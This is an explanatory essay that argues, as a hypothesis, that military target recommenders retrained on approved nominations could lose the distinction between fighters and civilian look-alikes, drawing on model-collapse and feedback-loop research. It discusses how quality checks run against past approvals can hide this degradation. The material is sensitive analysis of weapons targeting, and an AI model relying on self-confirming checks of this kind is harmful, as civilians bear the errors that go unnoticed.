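# Model collapse and military target-recommendation systems retrained on their own approved nominations

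## How a target recommender learns, and the argument that it could degrade itself

A target recommender is software that scores people, objects or places and proposes the high scorers to military staff as possible targets. Armies collect more phone records, camera footage and satellite imagery than their analysts can review, and the software reduces this material to a list. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a United States system that commanders already use to generate lists of targets, such as radar stations and missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

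Model collapse is a known fault in generative models, which produce text and images. When developers train these models on the output of earlier ones, the new models progressively lose information about the original data, starting with the rare cases. Something similar might happen to a target recommender if an army retrained it on recommendations that its own staff had approved. The rare cases it could lose include the civilian who looks like a fighter in the data. There appears to be no public experiment on a fielded targeting system, so the argument relies on statistics, experiments in other fields and reporting about real systems.

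### From a phone signal to a training example

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, illustrates the first steps with a fictional case. An army is watching a disused community centre in enemy territory and tracking every phone that enters. According to telecoms registration data, one phone belongs to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Machine translation turns part of a text message sent from that phone into "launching soon", which triggers an emergency protocol.

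The army also gives each resident a score from 1 to 10, meant to show how likely that person is to belong to the opposing army. The score is based on features, which are recorded facts about the person. Christo's features include six calls to members of the opposing army in two weeks, three camera sightings near one of its major bases, and a list of Facebook connections, about 30% of whom are members. His score is seven, the threshold at which the system classifies a person as a member, so the software puts him forward. This proposal, made before any person has ruled on it, is called a nomination.

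An analyst now has three minutes to confirm or reject it. She can see the original text of the message but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. She scrolls through some machine-translated posts, skips the rest of the evidence and confirms, which counts as an approval. Command soon signs off and sends a drone.

The part of this process that matters for model collapse is the record it leaves. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a record moves through any decision system that contains a learned model. In the paper's notation, a person has features *x* and a true outcome *y*. The model computes a prediction *ŷ* from *x*, and a threshold rule sets the decision *d* to 1 if *ŷ* reaches the threshold and to 0 otherwise. Once someone has observed the outcome, developers can add the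 pair (*x*, *y*) to the training data for the next model.

In Christo's case, *x* is the row of calls, sightings and connections, and *ŷ* is seven. If the army stores that row with the answer "target" because the analyst approved it, and then uses it to update the model, the next person with a similar row will tend to score a little higher. A retraining round is one full cycle of using the system, collecting its records and updating the model on them.

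In the textbook cases, *y* is an observed outcome. A bank that grants a loan, for example, later finds out whether the borrower repaid. In Christo's case, the system stores the analyst's ruling as *y*, although nobody has observed whether he belongs to the opposing army.

The bank shares another problem with the army, which is that it learns about repayment only from people who received a loan. Similarly, employers learn about the skills only of those they hired, and police forces record crime only where they patrol. Pagan and colleagues call this an ML model feedback loop, in which the pair (*x*, *y*) enters the data only when the decision was positive. There is no such loop where records enter regardless of the decision. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes the same problem, also called one-sided feedback, in film and news recommendations, where users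 give feedback only on the items that the software showed them. A man in Christo's town who scores six gets no review, so if the score was wrong, there is no record of the error.

This kind of feedback does not necessarily make a system worse. Pagan and colleagues found that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias, depending on which part of the system the decision feeds back into.

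### Counting the errors

In machine learning, training data are the stored examples a model learns from. A label is the answer attached to an example, here "target" or "not a target". A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, and a model that scores cases and applies a threshold is a classifier with two classes.

Take an invented town of 10,000 adults, of whom 100 are fighters and 9,900 are civilians. ("Fighter" stands here for anyone whom the army may lawfully attack.) A classifier that was right about most of them might produce these counts:

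| | Fighters | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the threshold: nominated | 80 true positives | 198 false positives |
| Below the threshold: passed over | 20 false negatives | 9,702 true negatives |

A false positive is a civilian the system wrongly nominates, and a false negative is a fighter it misses. The false positive rate is the share of all non-targets that the system wrongly scores as targets, which here is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%.

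Civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1 in this town, so 2% of the civilians is more people than 80% of the fighters. Of the 278 people nominated, 198 (71%) are civilians, even though the classifier is right about 97.8% of the town.

Raising the threshold generally lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. An army that set its threshold at eight would nominate fewer civilians and miss more fighters.

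The top row shows the nominations before a human reviews them. The reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong nominations that she rejects. At a catch rate of 50%, she would stop 99 of the 198 civilians and approve the other 99. An army cannot read these figures directly from its own files, because the table can only be filled in by somebody who knows who the fighters are, and the files contain only the 278 nominations and a ruling on each.

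### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A target recommender is a decision support system, which supplies information to a person who then decides. Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compared the two for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and drawing up lists, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the mission phase, while decision support can be used throughout the cycle. Nomination is part of the second phase, when staff draw up the lists.

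An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack that civilian unless something prevents the attack, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it.

In practice the distinction can blur. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages the selected target on its own. The distinction can also blur without any change to the equipment. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated outputs over one's own judgement, can turn an operator into what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver".

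The distinction matters for retraining because the two systems produce different data. A person approves or rejects each target a recommender nominates, and an army can store that decision as the label to learn from. A weapon that attacks by itself produces no such decision. It might also degrade if its makers retrained it on its own choices, but that would be a separate argument because no person would have filtered those choices.

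Not every decision support system learns. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that armies have used such tools for decades, and that the older ones follow fixed rules that always give the same output for the same input. Their example is a formula that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A formula has no training data, so retraining cannot degrade it. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. They treat target nomination as its own type, separate even from software that processes intelligence. The concern about model collapse likewise applies only to systems that nominate targets and learned to do so from data.

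### The argument in five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Models trained on their own output lose rare cases.
2. Armies retrain target recommenders on approved nominations.
3. Those approvals add little information that the model's scores did not already contain.
4. Civilian look-alikes, meaning civilians or civilian objects whose recorded features match those of a lawful target, are among the rare cases.
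5. Nothing else restores the lost distinction.

*Conclusion:* the distinction between lawful targets and civilian look-alikes erodes first, before the system's general accuracy does.

This is a hypothesis, and nobody appears to have published it in quite this form. The closest military statement is in *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay written at the US National Defense University. *Losing the Loop* warns that, without continuous validation, decisions can become "reinforced by internally generated outputs rather than externally verified conditions". The essay is more about commanders' judgement than about training models, and its warning is an opinion offered without data.

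The conclusion needs all five premises, so doubts about each one add up quickly. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and the five were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 33%. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are surely not independent and the distinction could also erode in some other way. Some of the premises are statistical claims that anyone with a computer can test, while others are about what armies do, which mathematics can't settle.

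Premise 1 is statistical. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which data produced by one generation of models pollute the training set of the next. In the early stage, the model loses information about the tails, the rare cases in a distribution. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data. The simplest reason is that a finite sample can miss a rare case by chance, and a model that was not trained on that case cannot pass it on. This account concerns generative models. A target recommender classifies real-world cases rather than generating data, so the argument holds only if the loss also occurs in classifiers.

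Premise 2, that armies retrain on approvals, is a factual claim that is hard to check. Wood and colleagues write that learning systems for decision support can potentially be retrained as conditions change, but they don't report that any army does this or uses approvals as the labels. An army could instead retrain on examples labelled by specialists or on the findings of later investigations, or it could leave the model alone between major versions. Wood and colleagues also stress that much about the design of military systems is classified, and Nadibaidze and colleagues found it hard to establish even which technologies the reported systems contain.

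Premise 3 combines a statistical point with a claim about how analysts behave. If an analyst approved every nomination, anyone could compute her labels from the scores and the threshold, so the labels would add no information about who is a fighter. Pagan and colleagues allow for a person in the decision who draws on outside information, written *z*, as well as the features and the prediction. In Christo's case *z* was close to empty, because nearly everything the analyst looked at came from the same system that scored him. Had she reached the translator and learned that the message was about a boat, *z* would have been decisive, and her rejection would have been worth storing. The claim about behaviour is that most approvals in real armies are like her three-minute one.

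A baker who delivers bread to the base that Christo passed would be one of the look-alikes in premise 4. He appears on the cameras near the base, calls soldiers about their bread orders, and is friends with some of them on Facebook. On those features, a model cannot distinguish him from a courier for the opposing army. Finer features, such as deliveries at six every morning, might separate them, but a model can learn to use those features only if its training data include some bakers labeled "not a target". Whether the data contain many such people or almost none depends on the army, but the effect of having few is a matter of statistics.

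The same premise explains why the loss could go unnoticed. Suppose that 50 of the 9,900 civilians in the invented town are look-alikes, and that the model at first correctly passes over all of them. If retraining made it nominate all 50 and changed nothing else, the error rate for look-alikes would rise from zero to 100%. The false positive rate for all civilians would rise only from 2% to 2.5%, and the share of the town classified correctly would fall only from 97.8% to 97.3%. A quality report built on those last two figures would show a slightly worse system.

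Premise 5, another claim about armies, is sweeping because it denies that any of several possible remedies is in use. The army might keep its original training data and mix them into every round of retraining. It might test the model regularly on known look-alikes, or feed back what investigators found after a strike. Annett and Giordano are pessimistic about this last remedy, writing that outcomes can end up "inferred rather than directly observed" when the data systems that informed a decision also report its effects. Researchers working on generative models, however, believe that as little as one data point from the outside world could prevent collapse, according to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026). They tested the idea on models much simpler than a full-scale AI system, as Gulf News' *How AI cannibalism could affect ChatGPT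 and other AI tools* explains.

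## What model collapse is and why rare cases disappear

A generative model learns how often things occur in its training data and produces new examples at roughly those frequencies. If each model in a chain learned from the previous model's output and every step were perfect, the tenth model would match the first. Shumailov and colleagues name three errors that prevent this.

### Where the errors come from

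*Statistical approximation error* comes from finite samples, which can miss rare cases by chance. It would vanish if the samples were infinitely large. Shumailov and colleagues treat it as the primary error.

*Functional expressivity error* comes from a model's limited capacity. Suppose traffic past a camera peaks at six in the morning and again at six in the evening. A model that can represent only one bell curve will put its peak around noon, when the road is empty, and more data will not help. If this were the only error, it would occur only once, because the next model could copy the first model's bell curve exactly.

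*Functional approximation error* comes from imperfect training. Even with unlimited data and a large enough model, the training procedure may produce a poor fit, for example because developers chose an unsuitable objective.

The errors interact. A more powerful model may cancel out some of the noise in its data, or it may copy the noise more faithfully and pass it on.

Premise 1 depends only on early collapse, when the model loses the tails of its training distribution, where the rare cases are. Late collapse would be obvious to anyone who looked, because the output would have little variety left.

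### The language-model experiment of 2024

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated retraining with OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 is about as bad as guessing among 34 equally likely next words. Training on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles, lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34.

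They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model, and they repeated the process with each new model. They ran two versions of the experiment, five times each. One used no original data after the start, and the other mixed in a random 10% of it at every round.

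Without original data, the models still learned part of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", an ambiguous phrase that is hard to reconcile with the starting value of 34. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, interpret the curves in an earlier version of the paper as a rise followed by a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. With 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor.

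Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-round model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the rounds, the models produced more of the sequences to which the original model gave high probability. They also developed a new tail of errors, made up of sequences that the original model would never have generated.

This experiment is weaker evidence for premise 1 than it may seem. It generated text by beam search, which keeps only the five most probable partial continuations at each step. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, point out that such methods over-represent common text even if the model is perfect. The experiment therefore combined two causes, chance and a built-in preference for probable text, which can be separated mathematically but not from the experiment's results.

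### Losing a rare case by chance

Take a category that makes up 1% of the original data, and draw a sample of 100 examples. Each example has a 99% chance of belonging to some other category, so the chance that the rare one is missing altogether is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If the next model learns only from that sample, it gives the category a probability of zero, so neither it nor any later model will generate the category. A category that survives one round can still disappear in the next. After ten rounds of 100 examples each, about 84% of such chains of models have lost the category.

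The rare category's average share across many parallel chains does not change, even though most chains lose the category. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, study a simple language model whose estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average. After ten rounds, the rare category survives in only 16% of chains, but its share in those chains has grown to about 6%, so its average across all chains is still 1%. Seddik and colleagues prove that every chain eventually ends with a single category, and that the chance of ending with any particular one equals its original share. The rare category would therefore disappear from about 99 out of 100 chains and be the only category left in the other.

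Diversity can be defined as the probability that two random draws fall into different categories. With *n* examples per round, the expected diversity after *m* rounds is exactly (1 − 1/*n*)^*m* times the original.

The Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, behaves similarly. Suppose that in every round somebody draws *n* values from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, the standard method of picking the parameters that make the data most probable. To estimate the variance, this method averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean. The values lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate comes out too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*. Over *t* rounds the factors multiply:

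expected variance after *t* rounds = (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* × original variance.

With 100 values per round, about 90% of the variance remains after ten rounds, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in every chain still shrinks to zero with probability 1. As with the categories, a few chains with a very large variance keep the average from falling while the typical chain narrows. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, find that this narrowing takes roughly *n* rounds.

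An organisation that retrains a model runs only one chain of retraining, so it doesn't benefit from an average over chains it never ran. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes this argument about large language models, whose developers can afford only one training history. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports a related result for AI agents that write to their own store of information. At one setting, the runs ended at opposite extremes and only 3.6% of 220 lay in between, so the mean described almost none of them.

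How quickly a single chain loses a rare case depends mainly on how many examples the original dataset contained. Suresh and colleagues show that a category occurring λ times in that dataset is still present after *k* rounds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/*k*). The chance of losing a category within ten rounds is therefore at most 0.7% if it started with 50 examples, and at most 61% if it started with five. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting "takes a long time" in these simple models. That is right for reasonably frequent words, but a category with five examples could well disappear within ten rounds.

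### Cutting the tail every round

Many ways of generating data favour common cases, which chance alone does not do on average. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes cutting a tail off from narrowing it. Language models often use top-*p* sampling, which cuts the tail off by keeping only the most probable words needed to reach a set total probability, say 90%. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls randomness, narrows the tail by shifting probability towards the most likely words.

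Discarding extreme values narrows a bell curve much faster than chance does. Suppose each round starts with an infinitely large sample, so that chance plays no part, discards every value more than two standard deviations from the mean, and fits a new bell curve to the rest. Each cut removes fewer than 5% of the values but reduces the variance to 77% of what it was, so only 8% of the original variance remains after ten rounds. Chance alone, with 100 values per round, would have left about 90%. A larger sample slows random loss but does not reduce the loss from a cut made in the same place every round.

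Dohmatob and colleagues work out what a missing tail does to a model that learns from the remaining data. They start from scaling laws, the observed regularities by which a model's error falls as its training data grow. Suppose that the *i*-th most common category has a frequency proportional to *i*^(−β), as word frequencies roughly do, and that the generated data contain only the *k* most common categories. A model trained on *T* generated examples then has a test error on real data of about

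*T*^(−(β−1)/β) + *k*^(−(β−1)).

More data shrink the first term but not the second. If β = 1.5 and *k* = 10,000, and constant factors are ignored, going from a million to a billion real examples would cut the error from about 1% to 0.1%. With generated examples, the error would stay above 1% no matter how many were used, because they never include the missing categories. Each further round of generation adds another term like the second. Dohmatob and colleagues saw the error level off as predicted when they trained Llama2-7B, a much larger language model than OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text that earlier versions had generated.

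In this analysis, a finite dataset also cuts the tail, even if nobody intends it. When β = 1.5, a model trained on a million examples retains only about the 10,000 most common categories, because the rest are too rare to appear reliably in the data.

If any fixed share of the training data is real, the error eventually starts to fall again, at least in tasks where each input has a single correct answer. The smaller the real share, the more training examples this takes. With 1% real data in the example above, it would take about 100 million.

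### Replacing data and accumulating data

The calculations of random loss above assume that each model learns only from its predecessor's output. A line of notation corrected in *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the proofs of Shumailov and colleagues assume this too. Researchers call this retraining method "replace". The alternative, "accumulate", trains each model on the original data and all the data added since.

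The main objection to premise 1 is that accumulating data prevents collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. After each round they generated a new dataset of the same size and either replaced the old data with it or added it to the old data. Test error rose when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell in every model they tried when they accumulated it. The bigger dataset alone did not explain this result, because purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate still led to worse models, though more slowly.

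They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Call the error after the first round *E*. After *n* rounds of replacing, the error is *nE*. After *n* rounds of accumulating, it is

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times *E*. At 100 rounds that means 100*E* against 1.63*E*. The reason is that the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives. The noise it brings shrinks by the same factor, and squaring the error turns 1/*i* into 1/*i*².

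This result is strong evidence about average error but much weaker reassurance about rare cases. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on 200,000 photographs of faces. With replacement, the models ended up producing essentially one face. With accumulation, they kept the major differences between faces, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories, even though the original photographs stayed in the training data throughout. Glasses are the sort of minor detail that premise 1 is about. The test error also crept up, which it had not done for language.

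Dilution might explain this. Suppose that a category makes up 1% of the original data and that the models never generate it. After they add nine batches, each as large as the original data, the category's share of the accumulated data is 0.1%. All the original examples are still there, but they have much less influence on a model trained on all the data.

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies the task of estimating an average from accumulated data. If only the first batch is real, the error settles at the same 1.64 times its starting value, so keeping the first estimate and ignoring all the later batches would be more accurate. If at least half of every new batch is real, the error keeps falling nearly as fast as it would if all the data were real. When most of the new data are synthetic, giving the original examples more weight than the later ones also helps.

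A middle option is to train on the last few rounds of data and drop the rest. Seddik and colleagues simulated this with 100 runs of 500 rounds each, and found that a longer window delayed total collapse but did not prevent it. When they drew each training set at random from all past rounds, including the original data, only one of the 100 runs had collapsed to a single category by the end. The simulations used just ten examples per round, so the speed of collapse means little, but a full archive should still protect better than a moving window when training sets are larger.

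Shabgahi and colleagues tested a less favourable arrangement on current types of language model. At each stage they rewrote all the older text with the latest model and added a fresh batch of human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages. They did not reliably see collapse in fewer than six stages. The fresh text evidently delayed collapse, despite the repeated rewriting of older text.

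### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Under three of them, a model collapses when its average error on real data jumps catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: shrinking variance, the loss or blurring of whole clusters of data, the disappearance of rare cases, and the appearance of cases that never existed. The eighth, used by Dohmatob and colleagues, is a change in the scaling law.

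The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. Alemohammad and colleagues ran an experiment on generated faces in which the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulating data had avoided collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

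Definitions can also shift within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of tails, then prove that when bell curves are fitted repeatedly, their average distance from the original data grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues split that distance into two parts. The part due to shrinking variance stays finite. The distance grows because the curve's mean drifts at random, which is unrelated to the loss of tails.

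Their own view is that most of the alarm is misplaced. Developers of large language models do not delete the internet after each training run, and their datasets are enormous. In the simplest model of collapse, the number of rounds before only one category remains is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of how varied it is. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before they noticed anything. (Schaeffer is also an author of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so the two papers don't count as independent opinions.)

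That calculation is about total collapse, and a single rare case is lost much sooner. Under the bound of Suresh and colleagues, a category's protection depends on the number of its own examples, so a phrase that occurs five times in a quadrillion tokens is about as fragile as one that occurs five times in a thousand. Schaeffer and colleagues, the best-known sceptics of model collapse, forecast that average error will not grow catastrophically or without limit, but that "real tail data and modes will be lost", with the amount and speed unclear. They therefore expect some model collapse under the definition in premise 1.

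Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of model collapse. In their survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) describe collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and recommend keeping a high share of real data. They also write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. This is plausible if any rise in error counts as collapse, but doubtful if the error has to grow without limit.

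*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that, in networks of models that learn from one another, whether a model collapses depends on whether any chain of training data leads to it from a model cut off from stable data. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if those data come from a model that has access to stable data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* shows that, in some simple networks, successive learners trained on generated data can settle on a stable, structured dataset. This does not contradict premise 1, because a stable dataset can still lack exceptions it once contained.

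### When premise 1 holds

Models trained on their own output are very likely to lose rare cases in the long run if each model learns only from its predecessor or from the last few rounds, but this is not true of every training setup. If each model learns only from its predecessor, a case with a 1% share has about a 99% chance of eventually disappearing. The loss can happen within a handful of rounds if the original data contain only a few examples of the case. With dozens of examples, chance alone will almost never remove it within ten rounds.

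The premise holds more strongly when the procedure leaves out the same part of the distribution every time. That part is then lost in every chain of retrained models, even if the dataset is bigger.

Model collapse is much less certain when developers keep the original data and give it significant weight in training, or when a substantial share of each new batch comes from the real world and includes the rare case. Even a thousand new real examples will not help preserve a category that none of them contains, and keeping the original data cannot restore a case it never included.

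## Why a system that classifies differs from one that generates

The models in those experiments generated the examples that their successors learned from, whereas a target recommender classifies people whom cameras have recorded. If it misjudges the baker on Monday, the cameras still record him driving to the base on Tuesday. Because retraining does not make bakers rarer in the footage, the calculation in which a 1% category disappears by chance does not apply to them.

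This objection is correct, but it covers only half of what a model can lose. The probability that a person has features *x* and true status *y* splits into two factors:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*).

P(*x*) is how often a row of features occurs in the town, and P(*y* | *x*) is the chance that a person with that row is a fighter. A generator that learns from its own output can corrupt both. A classifier does not change P(*x*), at least until somebody acts on its output, but it estimates P(*y* | *x*) from the labels in the file. If those labels are wrong, the system could have data on every baker in town and still stop classifying bakers as civilians.

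### What can erode in a classifier

Labels can be wrong even when every input is real. If an analyst mistakenly approves a baker as a target, the baker's record enters the training data with accurate features and a false label.

It also matters which cases the army records. If it stores only nominations, there is no record when the system correctly passes over a baker who scores six, but a baker who scores seven goes into the file. The only bakers on file are then the ones the system got wrong, and the analyst has to mark them as civilians.

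Developers may also discard useful features. When they have hundreds of facts about each person, they often keep only those that best predict the label. Once the file lists enough bakers as targets, early-morning deliveries no longer predict the civilian label, and developers who trust the file may drop delivery times from the model.

The decision boundary separates the rows that the system nominates from those it passes over. Each retraining round redraws this boundary from the remaining labels, cases and features, so damage to any of them can move it.

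### Four feedback loops

Several research fields have studied systems that affect their own training data, and their terms overlap. It helps to separate four loops:

| Loop | What the next model learns from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training on generated examples | Inputs that an earlier model produced | Rare inputs disappear |
| Self-labelling | Real inputs with an earlier model's answers | Errors become the accepted answers |
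| One-sided feedback | Real inputs and outcomes, but only for cases that an earlier model selected | Errors about everyone else stay hidden |
| Performative prediction | Real inputs and outcomes from a world that has reacted to the model | The facts themselves change |

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, treat generative and classifying models in one framework and call the resulting changes "model-induced distribution shifts". They also apply the term "performative prediction" to self-labelling, because in both cases predictions become future labels. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, use the term for settings where the data can change in any way in response to the model. This section separates self-labelling from performative prediction because wrongly labelling a baker as a fighter does not change the baker's job. Performative prediction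 would occur if fighters realised the army was tracking phones and left theirs at home, so that a phone near the base more often belonged to a civilian. An air strike changes the town more directly than this.

Training on generated examples matters for targeting only if developers add synthetic images to the training data, and even then the classifier does not always get worse. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, trained image classifiers for up to ten rounds on a mix of original and generated images, retraining the generator each time. Most classifiers improved on images of coloured digits. On a harder set of images, the smallest network's accuracy fell by up to 20%, but two of three measures of the gap between subgroups improved for every network trained from scratch.

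The approval loop, in which an army retrains a model on the nominations its staff approved, combines self-labelling with one-sided feedback. Approvals provide only examples of targets, so the army has to find examples of civilians elsewhere. If it treats everyone below the model's threshold as a civilian and the analyst approves every nomination, all the labels are the model's own, which is pure self-labelling. If the army stores only the nominations, it has one-sided feedback without the observed outcomes that a bank gets on the loans it approves.

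Only 29% of the people nominated in the invented town were fighters. If the analyst approved every nomination, the file would list all of them as fighters. The closest experiments may be the hospital simulations by Adam and colleagues, which Taori and Hashimoto describe as adding false positives to the training data over time.

### Forty rounds of self-labelling

Wyllie and colleagues tested self-labelling on images. They trained a generator on the original images and then left it unchanged, so that it could supply new images of the same kind in every round. A labelling model, also trained on the original data, provided the labels for the first classifier. Every later classifier learned from new images labelled by the previous classifier.

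The classifiers' task was to separate digits below five from the rest in two sets of coloured digits. Their accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 rounds. They also became less fair across colour groups, and on one of the sets the gap in error rates between groups grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The results on photographs of faces are harder to interpret. Classifiers that predicted gender fell from 57% accuracy to chance within ten rounds, but chance on a two-way task is about 50%, so this was a drop of only about seven points. On another set, classifiers that predicted an attractiveness rating were close to chance almost immediately, because the fixed generator had already misrepresented the original data.

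Wyllie and colleagues then ran a version in which they also retrained the generator on its predecessor's images. The digit images became useless for training classifiers after 15 rounds on one set and five on the other. In one set of faces, one of the two gender groups eventually disappeared. With a stable supply of inputs, the loss was a milder 10–15% over 40 rounds. The objection from real-world inputs therefore has some experimental support, though stable inputs slowed the damage considerably without preventing it.

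As the generated digits degraded, classifiers trained on their predecessor's labels ended up 10–20 percentage points more accurate than classifiers trained on labels from the original labelling model. The original model performed poorly on the distorted images, whereas the chain of classifiers had adapted to them gradually. However, the chain was considerably less fair to the groups.

Monitoring may be the hardest problem. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each self-labelled classifier against its predecessor's answers, accuracy was nearly 100% and the gap between groups almost vanished. An army that tested each new model against past approvals could get a similarly reassuring result. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes a related effect, in which the measured error can shrink towards zero if users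 rely heavily on a system's predictions and follow them closely, because the new data increasingly consist of those predictions.

The digit experiments were close to a worst case, because each classifier learned only from the one before it. Accuracy fell much less when half the training data came from the original dataset.

### When the bias stays bounded

Taori and Hashimoto studied a less extreme form of self-labelling, in which the data accumulate. People label an initial dataset. In each round, people label *m* new examples, the current model labels *k* more, and the next model trains on all the data so far. The inputs always come from the same distribution, as the objection requires.

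Suppose that nothing in photographs of female doctors and nurses distinguishes one from the other, and that two-thirds of the women are nurses. A classifier that always picks the more likely answer will label every new photograph "nurse". If the new photographs double the size of the dataset, the recorded share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%, although the actual share has not changed. A model that labelled a random two-thirds of the women as nurses would make more individual mistakes but keep the recorded share at 67%.

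A target recommender with a threshold loses the uncertainty in its estimates, because everyone with the same features gets the same decision. An army could hardly preserve that uncertainty by nominating people at random. It could store the probability as the label, but an approval records a 67% chance as a yes.

Taori and Hashimoto measure bias as the difference between the model's predictions and the original data on some average, such as the share of nurses. They call a training method uniformly faithful with error δ if the average in its predictions stays within δ of the average in its training data, whatever the labels. Under that condition, they prove that the bias in any round is at most

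(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ.

A simplified calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose that the bias in the accumulated data settles at *b*. The model adds up to δ, so its labels have a bias of *b* + δ, while the human labels have none. The mixture stays at *b* only if

*b* = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (*b* + δ),

which gives *b* = *k*δ/*m*. Adding the model's own δ gives the bound.

If δ is three percentage points, the bias cannot exceed six points when people label half of each new batch, or 15 points when they label a fifth. If people label nothing after the start, *m* is zero and there is no bound.

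The guarantee also requires that δ not grow with the dataset and that the human labels match the original ones in quality. The second requirement is hard to meet in the approval loop. An analyst who approves a nomination because of its score has not supplied an independent label, so her approval belongs in *k* even though a person gave it.

The outcome varied widely between two experiments that each began with 50,000 human-labelled images and added 5,000 per round. In the first, half the images showed dogs and the rest showed nine other kinds of object. After 90 rounds, the share of images the model classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold. A classifier retrained partly on its own labels can therefore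 become more accurate overall while its bias grows slightly.

The second experiment used images of activities in which women outnumbered men, such as cooking. Women made up 70% of the people in the data, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. δ was therefore about 20 points, and the bound, 70% plus twice δ, came to about 110%, which rules nothing out. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time when it had labelled 80% of the new images, and 95% when it had labelled half.

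Most of this distortion came from ordinary training, before any feedback. Men made up 30% of the data but only about 10% of the first model's predictions, and feedback cut their share further, to 3–5% by the last model. This decline continued even though humans labeled half of every new batch.

For activities in which men outnumbered women, the predictions became more male. The feedback favoured whichever answer was already more common. A target recommender could therefore drift towards labelling either more people or fewer people as targets. If its file mostly listed people with the baker's features as civilians, retraining might teach it to miss the courier who shares them.

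### Losing the feature that separates two cases

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines variable screening, in which developers rank candidate features by how strongly each relates to the label and keep the top ones. If an earlier model supplied the labels, the ranking reflects how well each feature predicts that model's answers. Features that matter in reality can then rank too low to be kept, which Zhang and Chen call screening collapse.

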